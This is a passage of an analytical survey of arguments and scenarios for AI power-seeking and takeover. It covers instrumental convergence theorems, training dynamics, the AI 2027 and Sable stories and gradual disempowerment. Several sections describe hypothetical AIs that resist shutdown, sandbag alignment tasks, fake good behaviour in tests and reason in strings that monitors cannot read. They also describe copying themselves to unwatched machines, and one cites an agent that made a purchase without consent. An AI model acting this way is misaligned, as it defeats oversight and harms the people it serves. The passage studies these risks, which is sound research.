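"Most reward functions" does not mean most of the goals a developer might choose or a training run might produce. It refers to a count of rearrangements. Take any assignment of rewards to states, shuffle the rewards among the states in every permitted way, and see which option comes out ahead more often. (The full theorem does the same for an agent that is uncertain about its rewards.)

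Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three outcomes. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the assignments and a room has it in the other four, so staying on is best in two-thirds of all six. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one assignment in a hundred. This count gives every assignment equal weight, however odd the resulting goal would be.

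This is a clear mathematical reason why an agent with an arbitrary goal would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues also suggest that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment", but they call this a conjecture.

### Thorstad's objection and the best reply

Thorstad thinks people use "instrumental convergence" for claims of very different strength. Goal Realization is the claim that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Carlsmith's conclusion requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

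Thorstad points out that more money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Power may be useful for one of an agent's goals, but the agent will take it at everyone else's expense only if its goals as a whole favour doing so.

The room example supports him. Going from nine rooms to 99 raises the average best reward only from 0.90 to 0.99. Under those assumptions, an agent that even mildly disliked taking the other 90 rooms by force would leave them alone. The theorems show which option is better more often, but not how much an agent would sacrifice for it.

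Thorstad also argues that avoiding shutdown belongs later in the story. It would help explain how a system that already wants to disempower people survives their attempts to stop it, but not why it would want to disempower them. A preference for keeping options open does not obviously explain that either. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering humans might close options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

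Thorstad then modifies the model by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it, which would give engineers an easy fix for power-seeking. Anyone who replies that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike concedes that the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. Franklin-Hall's quarter-cells raised the same difficulty about mechanisms, because there too the result depends on how someone chooses to divide up the world.

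His most important objection is that shuffling a person's values doesn't show how likely that person was to turn out differently. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person narrowly escaped becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making crime any likelier. The likelihood depends on how the person came to have those values, which the model leaves out.

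Carlsmith partly answers the bank robbery example. He says that people hold back partly because they have roughly equal abilities and live under laws, and that most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. This is good evidence for Goal Pursuit, but it gives little support to the catastrophic version, because picking up a cheque hurts nobody.

A better reply is to concede that Turner and colleagues counted too many goals, and count only those that training leaves open. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár do this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, assume that the agent learns one of them, and place it in a new situation where it can accept or avoid shutdown. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.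 In the old lady example, an agent can learn not to rob her if robbery came up in training, but the rewards alone do not determine its values for situations that never came up.

Thorstad would probably answer that a capable system would extend its values sensibly to new situations. He asked GPT-4o whether, given the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, it would infect everyone alive with tumours to speed up research. It said it would not and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot's answer about its own conduct may differ from what an agent does in the middle of a long task. But the example does show where the two sides disagree, since Krakovna and Kramár treat an agent's values in new situations as largely unconstrained by training, while Thorstad expects moral understanding to constrain them heavily.

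No theorem about optimal agents can settle whether AI systems will seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to analyse the question and concludes that the convergence claim contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of limited use for prediction. To predict what a particular system will do, an author has to explain how training gave it its goals.

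### How training could produce the motive

The argument can start from two well-documented kinds of failure. In reward misspecification, developers reward something that only approximates what they want. Thorstad mentions an agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for seeing few dry ones, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. In goal misgeneralisation, a goal that worked in training leads to unintended behaviour in other settings. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value the keys, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

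Thorstad accepts that such failures will happen but doubts that they will be large enough to support the power-seeking argument. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that either gives far too little weight to human disempowerment or values something else so much that it outweighs the harm. Thorstad adds that many known examples involve very simple systems.

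Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* gives an account of human feedback that includes more of the missing activities. A company trains one model on many kinds of task, and human raters score its work. The model learns a great deal about the raters, because information about their beliefs and preferences helps it score well. Raters make mistakes, so a misleading answer sometimes scores higher than an honest one. Training therefore favours whatever scores highest over honesty. Later the company gives the model work that nobody can check, and the model could then permanently secure high scores by taking control of the scoring. Cotra assumes that developers are racing ahead with only basic safety measures.

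Most of these steps name an actor and a specific activity. The last step is a leap, because the model could have practised misleading a rater thousands of times, but not seizing control of the scoring process. Carlsmith returned to part of this problem in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which examines whether a model would fake good behaviour during training in order to get power.

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, also from 2022, Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann put more weight on how goals generalise. They describe models that learn to exploit errors in their rewards, come to understand their own situation, and develop internal goals that reach beyond their training tasks. Power would then help the models achieve those goals. Cotra's argument can work with a model whose only goal is high scores. Ngo and colleagues need the broader goals, and saying that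 models "develop" them leaves much of the mechanism unspecified.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks "a principled understanding" of how an agent's training history determines what it will do in new environments. They have begun to address this gap by studying agents trained on one or more tasks in sequence, covering more than 100 training pipelines and more than 250 environments outside the training data.

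Recent work has made more progress on how a tendency spreads once a model has it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition. This framework describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait, meaning any feature of a model's behaviour, more or less common. The team checked it against several training pipelines and models.

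A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), shows the basic logic using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation says that a trait's average level changes by the covariance between the trait and reproductive success, divided by average success. In training, a high score corresponds to reproductive success. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts at a task include a request for extra permissions, and that these attempts succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reweighted attempts by their success, the share with requests would rise to 0.06 / 0.51, or about 11.8%. The requests would become more common because they occur alongside success, even if nobody rewarded them directly.

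*Trait Hitchhiking* first demonstrates this with a toy policy, essentially a table of possible actions. Each action had a hidden quality, which determined its reward, and a trait that correlated with quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the equation reproduced both changes. But a trait that no action displayed could not become more common, even if it would have correlated with reward.

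Because of that limit, this process cannot amplify power-seeking in a model that never tries to gain power in training. However, the toy policy is a table, so nothing it learns about one action carries over to another. A neural network may well generalise from small habits to behaviour it never displayed in training. Selection among observed behaviours therefore neither rules out nor explains power-seeking that first appears after deployment.

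More varied training tasks may also make a system more likely to end up seeking reward for its own sake. *Physics of RL*, a theoretical analysis of a toy model, finds that even when reward-seeking reasoning starts out very rare, it dominates by the end of training if the tasks are varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. A plausible explanation is that finding out what scores well and doing it is reinforced on every task, whereas a habit suited to one task is reinforced only there.

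A model that seeks a high score does not necessarily seek power over people. The AI safety organisation Redwood Research treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluation. Its *Fitness-Seekers* says such motives are "far from certain" to arise, partly because developers have techniques that could make good motives score almost as well. A companion essay, *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, proposes ways these motives could lead to human disempowerment but calls the analysis inherently speculative. A model that cares about its score on the current task may have reason to tamper with the test, but permanent control over humanity would have no value to it unless it also cared about something longer-lasting.

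Trait Selection Decomposition turns one part of the training step into a schema. If a model already shows a measurable tendency, specialists can now ask how often it appears and how much reward it receives, and work out whether training will make it more common. This gives content to "training selects for it", which was a filler term. The step as a whole remains a sketch, because the framework does not explain where a tendency to seek power would first come from or why it would become an objective that persists outside training.

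The table divides the argument at these points. "Filled in" means that the argument already names the parts and activities. The other two grades, schema and sketch, are the mechanists' terms. The grades do not indicate whether a step will happen.

| Step | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers become able to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems | Schema | Engineers can describe how to build agents that plan, though the level of skill that makes them dangerous is vague. |
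| Companies and governments build and deploy them | Filled in | Carlsmith names the buyers' reasons, and the activities are familiar ones. |
| A tendency to seek power first appears in a model | Sketch | Cotra and Ngo and colleagues offer possible sources, but nobody can say which training would produce it. |
| Training makes the tendency more common | Schema | For a tendency that researchers can measure, they can calculate the pressure on it. |
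| The tendency becomes a lasting objective that persists in new situations | Sketch | Researchers cannot yet predict how goals generalise, and Thorstad and his opponents disagree about exactly this. |
| The system sees that power would serve the objective and tries to get it | Schema | Given the objective and the ability to plan, specialists can break down acts such as hacking or self-copying. |
| Its efforts grow until they permanently disempower nearly everyone | Sketch | "Scale" stands in for the defeat of every safeguard and every human response. |
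| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Filled in | This is a value judgment about a stated endpoint, so it has no causal gap, though people may reject the judgment. |

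## Stories of takeover and gradual disempowerment

Anyone who turns Carlsmith's argument into a story has to say what happens between an AI system's first attempts to gain power and the disempowerment of nearly everyone. Several authors have tried, but they disagree about whether there would be a takeover.

### Twelve scenarios out of 130 works

Stix and colleagues surveyed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Each scenario had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, taken from the EU's Code of Practice, the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus (an international statement of research priorities), and a US Senate bill. This requirement was easy to meet, because the bill covers any AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which includes much ordinary faulty software.

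The team cut 40 scenarios to 12 by keeping only those whose outcome they could cost. For six they found a published estimate for a similar disaster, and for the other six they did a rough calculation. Four of the twelve end in extinction, two in engineered pandemics, two in the disruption of critical infrastructure, and one each in war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. This filter could admit a scenario with a vague causal path if its outcome had a known cost, but would probably exclude a careful account of slow institutional change.

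The survey contains little information about whether a harm could be reversed. Stix and colleagues plotted the twelve scenarios by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm would be to interrupt. But the original descriptions had so little detail about persistence that the team used the same cost estimate for both. The scale is logarithmic, so a $30 billion disaster scores 71 out of 100, and human extinction, which they price at $550 trillion, scores 100. They left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature", although it is the endpoint of Carlsmith's argument. They suggest that later researchers could classify the extinction scenarios by what happens just before extinction, which would reveal more about the mechanisms.

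*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise finds few step-by-step accounts of how AI could go from its current abilities to posing a catastrophic threat. Three well-known accounts come closer than most to providing those steps. Each includes some details that help explain how one event causes another, along with others that only make the events easier to picture.

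### A takeover that begins inside one company

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues (2025) describe a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

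In the AI 2027 scenario, a model called Agent-4 largely runs OpenBrain's research by the autumn of that year. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks. A small part rewarded honesty, but graders could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases, and elsewhere a claim that merely looked honest scored just as well. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue its research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and with almost no concern for what people want. It plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. This account is close to Cotra's account of human feedback and has a similar gap, because nobody knows whether such training would produce those drives. Kokotajlo and colleagues present Agent-4's goals as one hypothesis and say that researchers have reached no consensus.

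AI 2027 handles barriers to takeover better than most such scenarios, because it gives a reason why each safeguard might fail, and a specialist could dispute that reason. Agent-4's tests are shorter and simpler than its daily work, so it can recognise them and behave well. Researchers still find evidence against it. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if it had been putting effort into doing them badly. Probes of its internal states also raise alarms, but such probes sometimes give false alarms. An employee leaks the findings to the press, Congress issues subpoenas, and government officials join a committee that oversees OpenBrain. But the committee's evidence is inconclusive, a Chinese rival is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs the company's cybersecurity.

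The scenario becomes less detailed after the committee's decision. In the "race" ending, according to the summary on the AI 2027 website, the AI uses superhuman persuasion to smooth its own rollout, its remaining opponents lose credibility, and a "sufficiently captured" government is very unlikely to shut it down. People build large numbers of robots for the AI, which then kills everyone with a biological weapon. "Captured" is a filler term, and so is "persuasion" when the reader never learns what the AI tells whom. Kokotajlo and colleagues know that they are guessing here, and compare the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They guess anyway because they think the story would lose much of its value if it simply appealed to the AI's intelligence at this point.

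Strevens's procedure is to remove details and check whether the outcome still follows. Many of them could be removed here, including the burrito that an early assistant orders, the 10,000 protesters in Washington and the 30% rise in the stock market. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging, and his co-authors joke that "the fun parts of the story are his". Some of the numbers are harder to classify. The rival has to be close enough to make a pause look dangerous, but it doesn't have to be exactly two months behind.

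The alternative "slowdown" ending shows that the long shared part of the story does not entail a takeover. It starts from roughly the same premises, but OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, so a decision by a few people makes the difference. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, changes causally important parts of the story by departing from that shutdown and giving OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind.

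Much of the criticism has been about dates. FutureSearch, whose forecasters helped with the timelines, expected superhuman coders to arrive later because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year on, it found many of the specific predictions "scarily close" to reality. The blogger titotal attacked the mathematics in 2025. The forecast relied on AI systems' "time horizon", the length of task they can complete, measured by how long it takes a skilled person. In one version, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, any number of doublings takes less than 50 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity on a fixed date whatever the initial time horizon.

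*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relies less on that method, in which it lists "huge weaknesses", and gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is about 2, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess would take about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19. His median date for full automation of coding had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These forecasts assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out government intervention, one of the barriers that a takeover story has to explain.

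The AI 2027 team puts actual progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. That is a good record for this kind of forecast, but it covers only the early part of the scenario, before any AI system attempts a takeover. Contrary to the scenario, China has not merged its AI companies into one national project, and leading American companies are less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by mid-2026. The lack of a Chinese merger probably matters little to the mechanism, because Chinese models are still only months behind and the pressure to race remains. Weaker security makes it easier for a model to escape or be stolen than the scenario assumes.

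In 2025 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticised the account of the takeover itself because the leading AI's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that the same progress should give people better ways to detect infections, secure computers and resist persuasion. In this story the AI that would build those defences is also the attacker, but that would answer his objection only if nobody else had a comparable system. In the group's own 2026 scenario, two other companies nearly do.

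### A story offered as one path among many

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable and lets it work on hard mathematics overnight, using a huge number of chips. Galvanic's monitors can read English, but Sable does much of its reasoning in strings of numbers. It concludes that more freedom would serve its purposes, and it behaves so that training doesn't remove this conclusion. Once customers are running many copies, Sable gets one onto machines that Galvanic doesn't watch. It obtains money and finds people to help it, some of whom don't know what they are working for. Later it causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medical treatment and for the work the dead used to do. People build the robots and data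 centres themselves. Sable eventually becomes far more intelligent, and its industry makes the planet uninhabitable.

Two of these details are important to the causal explanation. The difference between what Sable thinks in and what the monitors can read explains why a particular safeguard fails. The pandemic explains why people would hand over so much of the economy so quickly, and how an AI without a body would get factories. The names and the overnight timing could be different without affecting the explanation. The weakest step is Sable's late increase in intelligence, because everything after it depends on technology that the book does not claim to predict.

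Yudkowsky and Soares do not offer the story as a prediction, because they think the endpoint is much easier to predict than the path. Anyone can say that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. They also compare humanity to the Aztecs, who could not have worked out what guns would do before seeing them. If they are right, it is unreasonable to ask for a list of the AI's weapons.

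The ice cube is a poor comparison, though. People can ignore the molecules because thermodynamics is a well-tested theory about what happens on nearly all possible paths. We have no comparable support for the claim that a more intelligent agent nearly always defeats less intelligent ones who start with all the factories, armies and power stations. The Aztecs' defeat is better evidence, since they lost to strangers with unfamiliar technology, but local allies and smallpox also helped the Spanish.

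*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* presents the Sable story only as an illustration, so finding a hole in one step refutes very little, and a step that holds up does little to support the book's conclusion. At most, the story shows a path to extinction with no obvious impossibility in it. The claim that everyone dies rests on the book's general argument.

### Losing influence without a takeover

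Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control even if no AI system ever attacks anyone. They start from the claim that institutions serve people because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and a culture needs people to produce it and pass it on. This need gives ordinary people influence beyond votes and laws, because they can strike, emigrate, refuse to fight or stop buying.

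As AI becomes cheaper and better than people at more of this work, each institution needs people less. A company that automates undercuts competitors that don't. The government then gets more of its revenue from AI companies and less from taxes on wages, so it has less reason to care what wage earners want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue and can neglect their citizens. The changes also reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, rules that favor them speed up automation, and AI systems that produce much of the culture can make these changes seem normal.

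The gradual disempowerment story has hardly any vivid detail to remove. Its actors are kinds of institution, and their activities are hiring, taxing, lobbying and buying, which economists and political scientists already know how to study. Most of it is what mechanists call a schema. It resembles the explanations that Levy and Bechtel defend, because the pattern of connections matters more than which company or country goes first.

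The links are open to doubt, however. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil arrived. Many countries would likewise enter a period of automation with working courts, elections and a free press. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians for almost everything else, which would not be true of a state that could automate its police and civil service. No historical case settles this, because every state so far has needed many people.

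The explanation of why people couldn't stop the process is weaker still. They would presumably notice that they were losing influence, and while they still had votes and property they could tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that any company or country that held back would lose out to competitors, and that people would be losing the influence they needed to coordinate. This explains why a response might come late, but not why it could never come.

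The table applies the five questions to each account, taking the race ending of the first.

| Question | *AI 2027* | Yudkowsky and Soares | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Extinction | Extinction | Permanent loss of human influence, with no agreed way to measure it |
| Actors | Individual companies, models and officials, with stated abilities and access | One company and one AI system, with most governments in the background | Kinds of institution |
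| Activities | Specific up to the committee's decision, then "captured" | Specific for the escape, vague once Sable becomes far more intelligent | Familiar economic and political activities |
| Links | Argued step by step until the decision | Stated, but dependent on the general claim that the more intelligent side wins | Plausible, with unknown strength |
| Barriers | Tests, monitors, press and officials all appear | Monitors fail for a stated reason, and secrecy accounts for most of the rest | Competition explains delay but not permanence |

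### From lost control to permanent harm

All three accounts have to explain why people who lose control never recover it. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author of that scenario, raises the timing of a takeover and whether misaligned AI would kill people as separate questions. They should be separate, because readers can easily mistake an argument about one for an argument about the other.

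Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for four explanations: how a failure starts, how it spreads, why the barriers don't stop it, and why nobody can recover afterwards. Evidence for one does not automatically support the others. The paper also distinguishes three endpoints that need different explanations. Extinction requires an explanation of how every group of people dies, including groups that depend little on modern infrastructure. Irreversible collapse of civilisation requires an explanation of why the survivors never rebuild, and permanent disempowerment requires an explanation of why every realistic way of regaining influence has gone. A society's failure to recover after a hundred years does not prove that recovery is impossible.

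The spread of a failure is the best-studied of the four. Electricity supports communications, which support logistics and emergency services, and models show that linked networks can be more fragile than separate ones. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such results apply to real infrastructure only if somebody knows which systems depend on which. Safeguards that look separate can also fail together. In the data-centre story, a hospital that keeps its records and backups with the same cloud company could lose both at once.

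They make a similar point about switching an AI system off. Stopping one machine does not stop a process that runs through other machines, or through people who have already acted on its output. An organisation may also keep the authority and the physical means to shut a system down but have no other way to run its essential services. This dependence is an obstacle to shutdown even if the AI does not resist.

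Their probability accounting helps to keep the routes apart. Let C be a global catastrophe that AI helps to cause, E any of the three permanent endpoints, and Q the chance of avoiding all three if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term is for outcomes such as gradual disempowerment, which can happen without anything that looks like a disaster. Leaving it out of an estimate in effect sets it to zero. The formula also shows that safeguards can reduce the risk of permanent catastrophe while raising Q. Suppose that catastrophe has a 10% chance and that one catastrophe in ten is permanent, so the first term is 1%. New safeguards then cut recoverable catastrophes from 9% to 3% and permanent ones from 1% to 0.6%. The world is safer, but Q has risen from one in ten to one in six, so someone who looked only at Q would conclude that things had got worse.

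In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. Their hypothesis, Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, and considered how many people would be likely to survive each.

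The team thought that some people would most likely survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. It could not rule out extinction by a pathogen, though an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

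The RAND researchers concluded that ordinary climate change would fall short of causing human extinction, but that mass production of far more potent greenhouse gases could leave nowhere on Earth habitable. They call this "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). But they add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it, which makes it an odd falsification of a hypothesis about AI.

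The study's most useful result is a list of four things an AI would need on any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last is a serious obstacle, because power stations and data centres would soon stop if the people who run them died. Kokotajlo and colleagues and Yudkowsky and Soares deal with this by having people build robots first. This detail matters causally, because without the robots the AI would destroy itself by killing the people who maintain it.

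The first requirement is less secure. Vermeer says that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which seems right for the three they studied. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's ending, people die because an AI's industry ruins the conditions they need to live, much as farming and logging have wiped out species that nobody wished to harm. A sufficiently powerful and indifferent AI could do this without aiming at extinction. RAND's result does not cover this route, which still needs an explanation of how the AI came to control so much industry.

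The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND chose the wrong threshold. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI might likewise take control after killing very few people, or none, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND's researchers considered.

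The point about surrender is sound, and nobody should take RAND's findings as reassurance about loss of control. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that could occupy their towns, and five years later other countries' armies drove it out. An AI would need an equivalent of the occupying army, and a takeover story would also have to show that no one was left who could reverse the conquest. The Observatory says that extinction could follow "if desired", which leaves open why an AI that already had everything it wanted from people would desire it.

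### The case that ordinary safeguards would hold

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think takeover stories go wrong well before the last step. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate progress in AI methods from turning those methods into products, and both from adoption, which is slow. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also distinguish capability from power, because a system, no matter how clever, can act on the world only through the access that people give it or fail to deny it.

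Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to be detected early. An AI that pursued its instructions without any common sense would botch small jobs, so nobody would trust it with large ones. They acknowledge that a system that behaved well only during tests would get past this filter, but they regard that as an engineering problem with several defences, including audits, monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs. In effect, they answer the fifth question on the checklist for the opposing case, by naming the barriers and saying why they should work.

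For now, they have a strong case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The dispute is about what happens if systems become much more capable while safeguards improve at their usual speed.

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project, 2025) replies that a hospital's caution does not slow down an AI company that is automating its own research, because the company is its own customer. Later figures give this some support. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their coding uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Employees of an AI company may well overestimate their uplift, and a study by the evaluation group METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought its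 figures were too low. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, though its size is uncertain. The early part of a takeover story requires fast adoption only inside one company.

The reply also argues that people give AI systems access before anyone has shown that it is safe. Stix and colleagues describe a user who asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought something without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before spending money. Asking a human first is one of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and it failed here in an ordinary product, though a shopping error is far less serious than a takeover.

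Later in 2025, members of the two camps wrote a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", roughly a system that can do nearly everything people can do, and that such a system would not be normal if companies built and deployed it within the next decade. They still disagreed about how likely that was. Much of the dispute over takeover stories is therefore about whether the AI system they begin with will exist soon, and more detail about the takeover would not settle that.

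Slow adoption is a much weaker reply to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability. Forty years is plenty of time to automate the work that generates most of a country's tax revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more human work will consist of supervising AI, which would keep people in charge if the supervision were real. But Sienicki and Sienicki note that a person can approve a decision without being able to evaluate it, and that an organisation can keep the right to withdraw a system long after its staff have forgotten how to work without it. Organisations could test for this loss of skill fairly easily by turning a system off for a day and seeing whether anyone can still do the job.

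## Process-tracing tests and events that have not happened

Turning an AI system off for a day would give evidence about gradual disempowerment long before anyone was disempowered. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the same result would be if the theory were false. Political scientists who study single events often face this problem. They use process tracing, which Collier (2011) defines in *Understanding Process Tracing* as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence selected and analysed in light of particular questions and hypotheses. The evidence comes from inside one case, which Wang (2026) defines as an instance, limited in time and space, of some type of phenomenon.

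*Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) gives an example from the 2000 US presidential election. The media declared Al Gore the winner in Florida while polls were still open in the state's western Panhandle, which is an hour behind the rest. John Lott used a statistical comparison to argue that the early call reduced George W. Bush's vote there by at least 10,000. Henry Brady instead examined the steps this claim required. For Lott to be right, enough Bush supporters had to have left voting to the last minutes, heard the news and stayed at home because of it. Brady concluded that the call had almost no effect.

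### The four tests

Stephen Van Evera defined four process-tracing tests in 1997, and Andrew Bennett, David Collier and James Mahoney developed them. Collier explains them with "Silver Blaze", a Sherlock Holmes story. A racehorse disappears, and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead with a shattered skull. Suspicion falls on Fitzroy Simpson, who had come to the stable looking for inside information. The stable boy on guard had eaten curried mutton laced with opium.

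A straw-in-the-wind test makes a hypothesis a little more or less plausible. Straker was carrying a bill for an expensive dress that his wife knew nothing about, so he may have needed money badly enough to sabotage his own horse. The dog at the stable did nothing in the night, which suggests that it knew whoever took the horse. Both clues point towards Straker, but he could still be innocent.

A true hypothesis should pass a hoop test. If Simpson killed Straker, he must have had a weapon, and he did carry one that would have served. That keeps him a suspect but doesn't show that he did it. Collier treats Simpson's timidity as a second hoop test, which he fails because the killer struck a savage blow. But a reader who thinks timid people are occasionally savage would call the same clue a straw in the wind, because the type of test depends on what the investigator already believes.

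A smoking-gun test is one that a false hypothesis would rarely pass. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the drugged mutton came from Straker's household, so the plan to drug the stable boy must have started there. Without this clue, the household could still have been guilty.

A doubly decisive test confirms one hypothesis and eliminates all the others. Collier, following Bennett, says that single tests of this strength are rare in social science, though a combination of weaker tests can sometimes achieve the same result. Holmes rules out both Simpson and the possibility that Straker killed himself. Weaker clues then suggest that Straker was trying to lame the horse with a surgical knife and that it kicked him. Some sheep nearby had gone lame, apparently because he had practised on them. The case against the horse rests mainly on eliminating the other suspects, so it depends on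 the list of suspects being complete.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that every test combines a fact about the case with a general rule. If the rule has many exceptions, a hoop or smoking-gun test weakens into a straw-in-the-wind test. Reliable rules about politics are scarce. Bernstein, Lebow and colleagues (2007), in *Social Science as Case-Based Diagnostics*, complain that even the most robust ones, such as that weaker states are less likely to attack stronger ones, are close to trivial and have important exceptions. Mahoney is less troubled by triviality, because a trivial rule makes for a very good test if it is almost always true.

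The same applies to AI. The rule that an agent cannot copy itself to a machine it cannot reach is trivial, and it supports a firm hoop test for any story in which an AI escapes. Yudkowsky and Soares's story depends on the rule that the more intelligent side wins, which is far more interesting but much less secure.

### The tests as likelihood ratios

Hardly any real evidence is strictly necessary or sufficient. In an addendum written in 2019, Collier recommends the work of Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, who turn the two yes-or-no questions behind the four tests into continuous scales. *Process Analytics in Political Science* describes this Bayesian approach as the standard one in the field today. It rests on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Writing H for the hypothesis and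 E for the evidence, Bayes' theorem says:

new odds of H = old odds of H × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

If the researcher looks for the evidence and doesn't find it, the ratio uses the probabilities of not finding it instead.

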